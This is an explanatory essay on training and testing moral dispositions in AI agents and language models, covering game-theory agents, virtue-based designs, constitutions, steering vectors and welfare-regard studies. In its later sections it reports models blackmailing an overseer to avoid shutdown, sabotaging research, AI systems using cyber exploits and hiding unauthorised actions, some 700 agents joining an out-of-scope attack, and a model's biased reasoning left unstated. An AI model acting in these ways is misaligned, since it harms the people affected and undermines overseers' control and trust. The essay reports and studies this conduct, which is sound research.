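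Only the equality agent learned to protect itself from the selfish one. But its reward is the same whether both agents do well or both do badly. In a second game, the Volunteer's Dilemma, each agent gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, yet two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in 40% of runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equality agent also exploited the more cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs, although this faded with longer training. Mixing equality with kindness didn't help, because the mixed agent still got a higher reward from cooperating with a defector (0.7) than from defecting too (0.5).

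The game affected behaviour as much as the reward did. When the selfish agent played against the four cooperative agents, both sides cooperated in none of the Prisoner's Dilemma runs, over 40% of the Volunteer's Dilemma runs, and over 55% of the runs of a third game, the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation gives both players their best outcome. The selfish agent had the same reward in all three games, so frequent cooperation is weak evidence of a kind disposition.

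### From games to language models

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) then used rewards of this kind to train Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. The prompt gave the points as a table, and the model had to choose "action1" or "action2". The prompt didn't mention cooperation or the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the model couldn't simply repeat text about the game from its training data. In the main experiments, the opponent copied the model's action from the previous round.

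The model learned to defect when its reward was its own points, and to cooperate when its reward was both players' points. When it was penalized for defecting against a cooperator, it almost never did so, and it came to prefer cooperation in general. In every prompt, the model was asked which action would "achieve the highest possible score in points". In a single round that action is defection, so the moral rewards trained the model to override the goal in its prompt. This is useful if the goal is bad, but worrying in a delegate that is supposed to be faithful to its user.

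The effects of selfish training were also reversible. Models rewarded for their own points in the first half of training and given a moral reward in the second half later played much like models trained only on the moral reward.

To see how far the training generalised, Tennant and colleagues tested the models on four other games, with new names for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. The model with the penalty almost always kept to its norm. The utilitarian model cooperated in every game, whatever the points. This worked well in most of them, but it did badly in the one game where the players could reach the highest total only if they defected. The model had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise everybody's points. Training on the Prisoner's Dilemma alone could not have separated these two dispositions, because both lead to the same choice in that game.

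The models had partly learned to associate the names "action1" and "action2" with their original meanings, so their behaviour changed when the researchers swapped those meanings. The models also tended to choose as they had in the game when an unrelated request offered the same two names but no points. The other games used new names, "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting, so a model that had only learned to prefer the lower number would have looked cooperative there too.

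*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* also points out that norms have a practical advantage over a utilitarian reward, which requires knowing the outcome for everyone. The norm against betraying a cooperator requires only remembering the other player's last move.

Developers can also train a language model on worked examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two models trained on choices the researchers calculated from a utility function. One parameter of the function was 0 for the "rational" model and 0.5 for the "moral" one. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Both models consistently proposed equal splits. A selfish player may well offer half if it expects the other to refuse a smaller share, so we can't tell from the offer which disposition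 produced it. Both models also sometimes acted inconsistently with their stated beliefs about the other player.

### Networks of virtues

A reward for kindness captures very little of virtue ethics, which is about a person's whole character and how it develops with experience. In 2022, two years after Tolmeijer and colleagues had found no machine that relied on virtue ethics alone, Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, presented what he described as the first. His design works in six steps:

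1. An input network classifies the situation and passes it to the relevant virtue. For example, somebody drowning calls for courage.
2. A network for that virtue decides what to do.
3. The agent acts.
4. An outcome network classifies the result.
5. A reward system checks whether the result brought the agent closer to its overall goal. Stenseke calls this goal *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing.
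6. A learning system strengthens or weakens the virtue accordingly.

The experiment represented each virtue as a number from −1 to 1. Courage ran from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceit to truthfulness. This follows Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices.

A hundred agents lived on an island in a simulation called BridgeWorld. Every day, each agent crossed a bridge to one of four other islands to look for food, with a 10% chance of falling into the water. Agents who had crossed the same bridge could attempt a rescue, but if it failed, the rescuer drowned along with the agent who had fallen in. Agents could also ask one another where to find food and beg for food. Helping never benefited the helper at the time, but everyone did worse if nobody helped.

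An agent attempted a rescue if its courage was higher than the *stream level*, a random number from −1 to 1 that represented the danger. We can work out the best value for courage from Stenseke's rules. A rescue succeeds with probability (1 − stream level)/2. One agent dies if nobody attempts a rescue, and two die if a rescue fails. An attempt therefore reduces the expected number of deaths only if its probability of success is above 1/2, which requires a stream level below 0. So the best value for courage is 0, halfway between cowardice and recklessness.

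Whether the agents learned anything like this depended on their goal. Stenseke compared several goals, with and without a rule that let agents copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same goal:

| Agents' goal | Death rate | Death rate with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Their own interests | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | – |
| Praise from other agents | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| A mix of selfish and selfless goals | 1.84 | 1.80 |

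Praise worked only slightly better than no learning. Other agents praised anyone who attempted a rescue, however strong the current, so learning pushed courage up towards recklessness and never back towards 0. Agents that didn't learn had the advantage that extreme self-sacrifice tended to die out, because new agents usually inherited the average virtues of two existing ones. A machine that learns from people's approval could likewise become reckless if people approve of every attempt to help without checking whether it was wise.

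Stenseke considers the objection that this is really consequentialism, since outcomes drive the learning. He replies that outcomes only shape the agent's character, which then produces the action. Unlike a robot with a consequence engine, the agents don't simulate the results of a rescue before attempting one. But the character in this experiment is very simple. Stenseke wrote the rule that compares courage with the stream level, and learning only adjusted three numbers. Each situation also involved only one virtue, so an agent never had to choose between being honest and being kind. Stenseke acknowledges this simplification.

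Few researchers have followed this route. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed papers published before January 2024 and classified only four as virtue ethics. It also found that researchers usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, so there is little evidence about which theory makes the best reward.

### Virtues with adjustable settings

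In BridgeWorld, experience determines an agent's character. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024), users set a robot's character by hand, because two care homes may want different behaviour from the same machine. The simulated robot reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose, or alert a care worker. Its written rules require it to alert a care worker.

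The robot has three settings, for how much it favours the resident's autonomy, how much it favours their wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept. It breaks a rule only if two conditions hold. The most similar cases in its memory, which contain the opinions of an experienced care practitioner, must support the exception, and the exception must also fit the robot's character. For example, if the wellbeing setting is C, the robot won't break a rule for the sake of autonomy when the action's wellbeing score is below

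(C − 10) / 10

At a setting of 8, this limit is −0.2. At a setting of 2, it is −0.8, so the robot will accept a much greater loss of wellbeing.

Ramanayake and Nallur tried four characters. When a missed dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four alerted the care worker as soon as the resident had acknowledged the reminder without taking the medicine. With a first missed painkiller, they behaved differently:

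- A robot that favoured autonomy and accepted risk reminded the resident a few more times and then made a note.
- A robot that favoured wellbeing tried another reminder and then alerted the care worker.
- A robot that favoured autonomy but avoided risk just kept reminding the resident, because making a note was too risky for it and raising the alarm too intrusive.

Two ethicists rated most of the robots' behaviour between 3 and 5 out of 5. The lowest rating, a 2, went to a moderate robot that repeatedly asked a resident to take a medicine of little importance. One ethicist also marked down the robots that favoured autonomy, because they followed expert opinion in a case where their character suggested they should override it.

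Three settings can't describe every character a care home might want in a robot. Ramanayake and Nallur give the example of a robot that raises the alarm at once over a painkiller but is patient about blood-pressure medicine. No combination of settings produces this, because any robot strict enough about the painkiller is also strict about the blood-pressure medicine. A care home could instead change the cases in the robot's memory, but only within the limits of the robot's character.

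### Dispositions described in prose

A language model can learn from ordinary writing, so its designers can describe a character in a document and train the model to fit the description, without having to reduce the character to a few numbers.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is one such document. OpenAI now organises it around five values, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026): faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should serve what people value, and should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. London and Heidari would judge the child who brings a different watering can in much the same way, since the request matters mainly as evidence of what the person wants. Users have a say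 only within the limits set by OpenAI's boundaries and human oversight, much as they do under the engineers' version of hard and soft ethics. OpenAI says it relies on values because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

A description like this is useful only if training can turn it into behaviour. Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, called a constitution, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training a model to act on it. The experiments mostly used older models, which had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model handling a company's email discovers that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models blackmailed that person. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across this test and two others,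 which covered sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving properly in very similar dilemmas. This barely helped. They then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and strongly opposed to deception, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant in these examples behaved no better than before, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. For a third kind of training, they wrote conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The results, with the amount of training text in tokens, were:

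| Training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated audit that covered a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas didn't improve the results, whereas the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on similar dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less useful as a warning, because a model can pass it and still have the underlying problem.

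In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, training on the advice lowered misbehaviour in the tests only slightly, to 19%.

The explanation is probably the same as for the utilitarian Gemma model. Examples of good behaviour are compatible with many dispositions. An assistant that refuses to blackmail an adulterer may be honest, or may only have learned to avoid that kind of story. Reasons rule out some of these possibilities. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where they trained models on documents about a specification before training them on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if their specifications differed.

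Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many involved situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. They described the AI character's reasoning and feelings as well as its actions. The benefit persisted after a later round of reinforcement learning.

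The disposition also doesn't seem to have been very robust, because it depended on who the model was playing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers about "Claude's" beliefs and its own.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model had trained on reasoning. In more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. The two companies used different models and documents, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Anthropic's documents described one character in great detail, which may be important.

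*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives a gloomier assessment from inside Anthropic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which shows that some training carries over to new situations, though mainly in small and medium-sized models and fictional tests. Lindsey's assessment is probably the better guide to how reliable such training is in practice. Kutasov and colleagues themselves warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

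### Adding altruism to a model's internal state

Training changes a model permanently, but *activation steering* changes its behaviour only while it runs. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. If altruistic answers tend to come with one pattern of activations and selfish answers with another, the difference between the patterns gives a direction, or vector, that a developer can add to the model's activations.

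Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. They took 50 everyday moral dilemmas, on subjects such as giving to charity and helping coworkers, and had the model answer each one under instructions to be altruistic and under instructions to put itself first. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the answers, and the researchers kept the pairs that showed a clear contrast. They then calculated

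x = average of (activations for the altruistic answer − activations for the selfish answer)

at layer 20 of the model's 28 layers. To steer the model, they replaced that layer's activations a with

a + βx

where β sets how strongly they pushed. A positive β pushes the model towards altruism, and a negative one pushes it away.

The dictator game was one of several games used to test the effect. With $100 to divide, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 with β = 3. In its explanations, steering raised the use of the word "kind" from almost never to about once per answer, and the model almost stopped mentioning "utility".

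The number β works a little like the weight on another person's interests in a utility function, but its effects are much less predictable. As β fell below zero, the model first became slightly more selfish, but below −2 its offers in two of the games rose. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may be a separate direction inside the model rather than the opposite of altruism. At extreme values of β, the model became incoherent and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

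A model's altruism also seems to be partly separate from the altruism it expects from others. Sun and Zhang built a second vector from answers that predicted how generous other people would be. This vector changed the model's predictions about other players more than the first vector did. In principle, a developer could therefore make an assistant generous without making it naive about other people, which would have helped the cooperative agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

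Steering sometimes changed the model's words much more than its actions. In one game, the model had caused another player to lose $100 and could pay some of it back. When β rose from 0 to 5, GPT-4.1-mini's altruism ratings tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%.

The researchers used a vector for forgiveness to steer the model as it decided how much money to entrust to a player who had previously kept everything. Without steering, its answers expressed sympathy for the other player's difficulties. As the researchers increased the steering towards forgiveness, its answers discussed rebuilding confidence more, but it sent less money. At high settings it recommended a cautious amount of around $30, and GPT-4.1-mini rated these answers as highly forgiving.

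## Testing whether a system has the disposition

The most direct way to test for a disposition is to produce the stimulus and watch for the manifestation. For example, to test whether an assistant is helpful, a tester can present it with someone in need and see whether it helps. This test relies on the simple conditional analysis, but philosophers have found cases where that analysis gives the wrong answer. Similar cases can mislead anyone who tests a machine.

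### Finks, masks and mimics

A *fink* adds or removes a disposition when the stimulus occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the original example, by C. B. Martin. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a dead wire is attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, so it is live according to the simple analysis, even though it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead just before contact.

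Suppose a company runs a helpful but expensive assistant, and its software switches to a cheaper, curt one whenever a user sounds desperate. The original assistant is helpful, but the software replaces it just when a user needs help. An inspector might face the opposite problem if the software loads a more helpful version whenever it recognises a test.

A *mask* leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, a filter that deletes every message about medicines could mask an assistant's disposition to help someone who has taken the wrong pills.

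A *mimic* produces the behaviour without the disposition. David Lewis imagined a Hater of Styrofoam, who tears apart any styrofoam dish on hearing it struck. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. A robot that helps only because a hidden operator is steering it is a close parallel. The selfish agent in the Stag Hunt is a looser one, because it cooperated only when it benefited from doing so.

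| | Does it help in the test? | Was it disposed to help beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Fink that adds helpfulness | yes | no |
| Fink that removes helpfulness | no | yes |
| Mask | no | yes |
| Mimic | yes | no |

Lewis revised the analysis to deal with finks. On his version, a thing has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the stimulus occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the manifestation. A live wire, for example, has free electrons and would conduct if it kept them. A tester can carry out this thought experiment on software, though not on a person. B might be a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and the tester can run a copy of them without the switching software.

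Masks are harder to handle, because the wrapped glass keeps all its intrinsic properties and still doesn't break. Gebharter (2021) says in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily. Gebharter analyses dispositions with networks of causes instead, and Friend uses equations in a similar way in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*. Both approaches suit machines, since a tester can often change one cause, such as a filter, and leave the rest alone.

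A fink can also be part of the object itself. Sungho Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and a built-in property that would remove this microstructure if anything struck it. Choi argues that the object isn't fragile, though other philosophers disagree. A model would be like this if its training made it unhelpful as soon as a certain phrase appeared in its input. Choi's view seems better for a buyer, because anyone who copies the model's weights also copies the fink.

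### Listing every condition

A common reply to the counterexamples is to specify the conditions more fully. On this view, the wrapped glass isn't disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck *without packing material*. The simple analysis gives the same results. Donati and colleagues adopt this strategy and say they can "luckily" assume that the stimulus includes every enabling condition.

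A designer who has to list the conditions has a harder task, because some may not occur to anyone. Using "other things being equal" to cover the missing conditions risks saying only that the machine would help unless it didn't. Manley and Wasserman describe another difficulty, which they call Achilles' heels. Suppose a sturdy concrete block would break only if it landed on one corner at exactly the wrong angle. When it is positioned to fall that way, it would break if dropped, yet nobody would call it fragile. Similarly, an assistant might help in thousands of tests but fail on one odd wording of a request that no designer would think to list.

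An account of dispositions based on the proportion of cases in which the thing would show the behaviour handles one-off failures better. It also suits testing, because a tester can run many varied cases and count how often the behaviour appears. But the tester still has to decide which cases to include, and a sample of polite requests in good English will leave out many people who need help.

Donati and colleagues' examples use lists of variables that are far from complete. They say that a person's psychological state can keep a disposition from showing, but apart from "readiness to leave", their variables describe only the surroundings. They presume that something interfered when a helpful person acts selfishly. This is reasonable for an occasional lapse, but if every lapse counts as interference, no behaviour could show that someone isn't helpful. A designer could avoid this by naming the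 interfering factors in advance and checking whether people help when those factors are absent.

### Helpful people in a hurry

Hurry would be an obvious factor to name. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, staged an emergency for students at Princeton Theological Seminary. They took the idea from the biblical parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and another religious official walk past a man left half dead by robbers, and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to help.

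Each student read either the parable or a passage about jobs for seminary graduates, then had to give a short talk on it in the building next door. An assistant told some that they were late, some that the people there were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, a man sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. He later rated the student's help from 0, for not noticing that he might need any, to 5, for refusing to leave him or insisting on taking him somewhere.

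Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some help. Darley and Batson report percentages and average ratings, from which we can work out the numbers of people:

| | Offered help | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Had time to spare | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3.0 |
| Expected now | 10 of 22 (45%) | 1.8 |
| Late | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0.7 |
| Talk on the parable | 10 of 19 (53%) | 2.3 |
| Talk on jobs | 6 of 21 (29%) | 1.3 |

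Only hurry had a statistically significant effect on whether the students helped. Questionnaires about how and why they were religious didn't predict who would help, and several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

The experiment does not establish its famous conclusion that even thinking about the parable makes no difference to helping. Students assigned the parable were 24 percentage points more likely to help, a larger gap than the 18 points between those with time to spare and those expected immediately. With so few students, the 24-point gap could be due to chance or reflect a substantial effect. Darley and Batson first say only that the effect was weaker than they would have expected, but *Good Samaritans in experiments* criticizes them for later stating that thinking about the parable did not increase helping. The result for hurry also rests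 on small groups, and the famous 10% figure means that one student out of ten helped. An error in assigning students to groups had put too many in the middle one.

Each student met the man only once, so Darley and Batson's experiment couldn't show whether anyone was consistent. It therefore doesn't refute Donati and colleagues' assumption that helpful people stay helpful in similar situations. The students who helped when they had time might also have been the most likely to help when late, even if being late made all of them less likely to help. Testing consistency requires following the same people from one situation to another. Darley and Batson mention a 1928 study of this kind, in which Hartshorne and May found that people who were honest in one situation were not particularly likely to be honest in the next.

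The seminary experiment is nevertheless, according to Upton, one of the three most prominent in philosophers' debates about *situationism*, the view that people's situations predict and explain their behaviour better than their character traits do. The other two are Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment and the Stanford Prison Experiment.

One reply from virtue theorists is that virtue is rare, so most people can be expected to fail a test of it. Another is that virtue involves more than outward behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* sets out the traditional view that virtues are dispositions to feel as well as to act, informed by reason. A student who hurried past and was upset about it may therefore differ in character from one who didn't care. The first reply works as a defence of the theory of virtue but is no use to a designer, who has to predict what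 ordinary users would do.

Virtue theorists can also point out that the late students had a reason to hurry, because the experimenter was relying on them. Darley and Batson write that "Conflict, rather than callousness, can explain their failure to stop." Some students seemed anxious when they arrived, as if they had decided to walk on and felt bad about it. Others apparently didn't realize until later that the man might need help. This difference matters for a digital delegate, which is never too rushed to notice that someone is in need. If its user would help on noticing but usually wouldn't notice, it is unclear whether a faithful delegate should copy the user's willingness to help or the user's usual failure to do so.

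Character may show more in how people help than in whether they do. Among the 16 who offered help, those with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to keep insisting after the man said he had taken his medicine and only needed rest. Some wanted to take him for coffee. Students who saw religion as a continuing search for meaning tended to offer help more tentatively and take his word for what he needed. A questionnaire that offers only "help" and "leave" would miss this difference, and so would a test of an assistant that only counted offers of help.

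### Raising the cost of helping

A machine that reliably helps may only mimic a helpful disposition and have some other motive. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, propose a test of motive that uses only behaviour. Their example is someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. We could assign the date to work elsewhere, or make the shifts longer, and see whether the volunteer still turns up. Psychologists test animals similarly, for example by doubling the number of responses required for each reward and noting when the animal gives up.

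Mao and colleagues say that one individual acts more morally than another if two things are true:

- It is less sensitive to cost when the behaviour is morally relevant.
- It still responds sensibly to cost when the behaviour is morally neutral.

The second condition rules out individuals that simply carry on with whatever they are doing.

The researchers tried the test on simulated agents that gather fruit. A tall agent can pick from trees and shrubs and can eat any fruit, but it can't tell red from yellow. A short agent can eat only yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees, and it succeeds only 30% of the time when it tries to grab fruit from a shrub. The tall agent helps if it picks a yellow fruit that the short one has just failed to get and drops it for the short one to eat. To make the tall agent give up more when it helps, the researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow.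 The tall agent can feed itself on either side, but it can't eat while crossing.

The short agent's reward was just the fruit it ate. The tall agent's was

reward = own fruit − β × (own recent reward − partner's recent reward)

where the penalty applies only if the tall agent is ahead. Suppose its recent reward is 10 and its partner's is 2. With β = 0.75 the penalty is 6, and with β = 0.25 it is 2. Mao and colleagues trained tall agents with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, using deserts of various sizes up to 15. They then tested them with deserts of up to 20, including in-between sizes that the agents hadn't met in training. The agents' weights no longer changed, but they had a memory that let them adapt during a game.

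The agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with 0.5 as the desert grew, and the one with 0.25 stopped helping once helping meant giving something up. The test ranked the agents correctly by how much weight the researchers had made them give their partner's share. This is some evidence that the test works, because the researchers knew the right ranking in advance, which nobody does for people or most AI systems.

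Mao and colleagues draw no conclusions about the agents' moral cognition because they tested only the first of their two conditions. Carrying yellow fruit about would be pointless if the short agent were absent, but they think the tall agents are unlikely to notice its absence and stop. The reward also isn't purely a motive to help, because it penalises the tall agent for being ahead, and the agent can reduce that penalty by eating less, which doesn't help its partner.

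### How models treat one another

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested much more capable systems. Language models increasingly work with other models, and the researchers wanted to know whether they show *welfare regard*, a disposition to consider for its own sake how their actions might benefit or harm others. Whether models have any welfare to consider is an open question. The tests measured only whether a model behaved as if it cared, in seven settings, including these four:

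- As a *manager*, the model receives code from a subagent, a second model working under it, which has received hostile comments from a reviewer. Does it comfort the subagent, or report the reviewer?
- As a *coworker*, it has filled a shared queue for computing time with its own jobs. Does it give up places to a second model that can't run anything?
- As a *peer*, it reads messages from another model that is stuck on a mathematical proof. Does it offer comfort or practical help?
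- As a *researcher*, it has to write an experiment that might be bad for the model it studies, such as one with an impossible task. Does it object, or add protections?

Claude Opus 4.8 met the criterion for welfare regard 38% of the time on average, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 met it 27–32% of the time. These averages combine very different kinds of behaviour, so the ranking depends on the choice of settings. Grok came second to last overall but gave up its places in the queue most often. Claude offered comfort more often than resources, and GPT did the reverse.

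As at the seminary, the situation mattered a great deal. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a distressed subagent in 43% of runs when they were managers, but supported a struggling peer in only 14%. Cassel and colleagues suggest that managers may feel more responsible. Testing only one of these settings would have given a misleading impression of the models.

The researchers then looked at what Claude's behaviour depended on. In one test, Claude could continue with its own task or abandon it to help a peer, whose message expressed one of five levels of distress. Claude kept working when the peer expressed moderate distress or less, but nearly always helped when the peer wrote that it had been stuck for hours and felt like a failure.

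In another test, Claude monitored conversations in which one agent was abusing another. According to the prompt, intervening would leave a certain number of other conversations unreviewed. In three of the six conversations, Claude always intervened when this number was below 3, and did so less and less often as it rose towards 200. In the other three, the number made no difference, which could mean a firm commitment or just a fixed habit.

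The recipient's label also affected how often Claude shared resources. Claude shared with a GPT model labelled as Claude Opus 51% of the time, and with a Claude Opus model labelled as GPT 15% of the time. The recipient's actual model had no significant effect. Concern for welfare might justify helping whoever is more distressed, but it is hard to see why that concern should depend on a label. Cassel and colleagues point out that a model might have some reason to trust its own kind more, though Claude didn't say it had one.

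### Costs to the helper and costs to others

Mao and colleagues take persistence under a growing burden as a sign of a moral motive. Cassel and colleagues take Claude's sensitivity to burden as what one would expect from genuine concern. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Mao and colleagues accept that even a sincere volunteer will stop if the shifts get long enough, and they are interested in how large the burden must be before that happens.

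It also matters who pays. In the fruit game, the cost of helping falls on the helper. By the simple score for weighted concern, an agent helps if the benefit b to the other, times its weight w, exceeds its own cost c:

w × b > c

With b = 10, an agent with w = 0.75 gives up when the cost reaches 7.5, and one with w = 0.25 gives up at 2.5. We can therefore measure how much an agent cares by the cost at which it gives up.

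When Claude monitored conversations, the cost fell on other agents whose conversations it wouldn't get to. If leaving each of X conversations unreviewed does an expected harm of h, and Claude gives everyone the same weight, it should intervene if

w × b > w × X × h

The weight cancels out, so with b = 10 and h = 0.5, a monitor should stop intervening at 20 unreviewed conversations whether it cares a little or a lot. A system concerned for everyone would give way to this kind of cost, as Cassel and colleagues say, but the point where Claude gives way doesn't show how strong its concern is. So both studies can be right if a moral motive means resisting costs to oneself and taking costs to others seriously.

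A working assistant's losses are hard to separate from those of the person it works for. When a model gives up its places in a computing queue, it may miss a deadline, which harms the person who set the task. An assistant that kept helping strangers no matter how much this set back its "own" task would do well on a test of how much it gives up to help others, but it would be a poor assistant.

A motive to help can be strong without being good, because it can lead agents to help with something they should not be doing. In a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, roughly 700 AI agents joined an attack that was outside the scope of their task. Cassel and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR found that the agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others.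 It is unclear whether concern for one another's welfare played any part.

Neither kind of sensitivity proves that a system has the disposition. Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that a model might simply be averse to text that expresses distress. Such a model would also help more as the distress increased, and it might well stop helping when it had to sacrifice too much.

An experiment on people suggests a way to separate the two explanations. Macmillan's *People Help When Either Empathy or the Cost of Not Helping Is High* summarises a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, who varied whether people would suffer by not helping. People with little empathy helped only if they would, whereas people with a lot of empathy helped either way. A tester could similarly let a model mute the distressed peer. A model that helped only to stop the messages would press mute instead, and one that cared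 about the peer would presumably still help.

Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues argue in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* that researchers who want to show altruism must measure every plausible selfish explanation and check that the link between empathy and helping still holds after accounting for them. A language model has learned from huge amounts of human writing, so tests of one should also account for the possibility that it is imitating how kind people talk.

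### What models say about their reasons

Models' explanations of why they helped seem to be like people's answers to questionnaires, which are much easier to collect than behavioural evidence but can be a poor guide to what people do. When Claude shared resources with a recipient labelled as Claude, it usually justified this as maximising efficiency (76% of sessions). When the label named another model and Claude kept the resources, it usually said it had to focus on its own task (87%). The situations were identical apart from the label. Claude also rated Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as about equally capable, so a belief that one would make better use of the resources doesn't explain the difference.

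Cassel and colleagues found that when the recipient was labeled as another Claude, most of Claude's transcripts didn't mention the recipient's identity. Claude admitted to being biased in 10% of cases and denied it in 3%. For every model except Kimi, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, so some models may have mentioned the recipient's identity in the full version. But they point to similar results in *Value Leakage* (2026), by Betley and colleagues, where models' values also influenced their answers without appearing in their reasoning.

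Kind words were also more common than actions that required some sacrifice or were awkward. Several models often comforted the subagent after the hostile review, but none reported the reviewer in more than 10% of runs. Sun and Zhang's steered model showed a similar gap between words and actions.

Claude's words and actions sometimes agreed. As a researcher, Claude voiced more concern about experiments on larger models and took more steps to protect them. Across 66 models, the rank correlation with size was 0.86 for concern and 0.81 for protection, where 1 means identical rankings. Claude also gave size as a reason, saying that lying to one very small model "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". Concern and protection did not match for GPT-5.5, whose exact size isn't public. Claude voiced about as much concern for it as for a model with 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network),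 but protected it as much as one with 2 trillion.

A test should therefore record what a model says separately from what it does, and vary details that shouldn't matter, such as names. The tester may also need to disguise the test. In fewer than 1% of Cassel and colleagues' transcripts, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but a model that doesn't mention the effect of a label could also fail to mention that it suspects a test.

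### Habits, skills and responsibility

How far we can trust a test result also depends on what kind of disposition the machine has. Kasirzadeh and McGeer follow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in distinguishing the dispositions of objects from the abilities of agents. A glass is fragile because of its structure and doesn't have to do anything to stay that way. An agent has to acquire an ability by practising and adjusting to feedback, and in living creatures the ability fades without practice. Some abilities are *habits*, such as reciting the alphabet, which people perform in much the same way every time. Others are *skills*, such as driving or moral reasoning, which people adapt to each new situation and keep improving.

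Kasirzadeh and McGeer liken a rule-based program to a fragile object. If an opponent keeps beating such a chess program with the same strategy, the program keeps losing in the same way. Donati and colleagues' delegate would be similar if it applied fixed records by a fixed rule. A system that learns from rewards, by contrast, has to practise, so Kasirzadeh and McGeer credit it with abilities. They call these abilities "blended" because they differ from human ones in several ways. For example, the abilities don't fade without practice, and anyone can copy them whole to another machine. But simpler learning systems can fail in conditions only slightly different from their training, and in ways that wouldn't trouble a person.

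Copying makes testing easier because a result for one copy of a system holds for every identical copy in the same conditions. But further training can change the disposition, so a tester has to repeat the test after every update. If the system learns during a test, the test can act as a fink, adding or removing the disposition.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer are mainly interested in responsibility. They worry about *responsibility gaps*, in which a machine makes a choice we would normally hold a person responsible for, but the machine isn't suitable to blame and no human is closely enough connected to the choice. Some theorists would keep such machines out of dangerous settings, and others would make developers legally liable even for harm they didn't directly cause.

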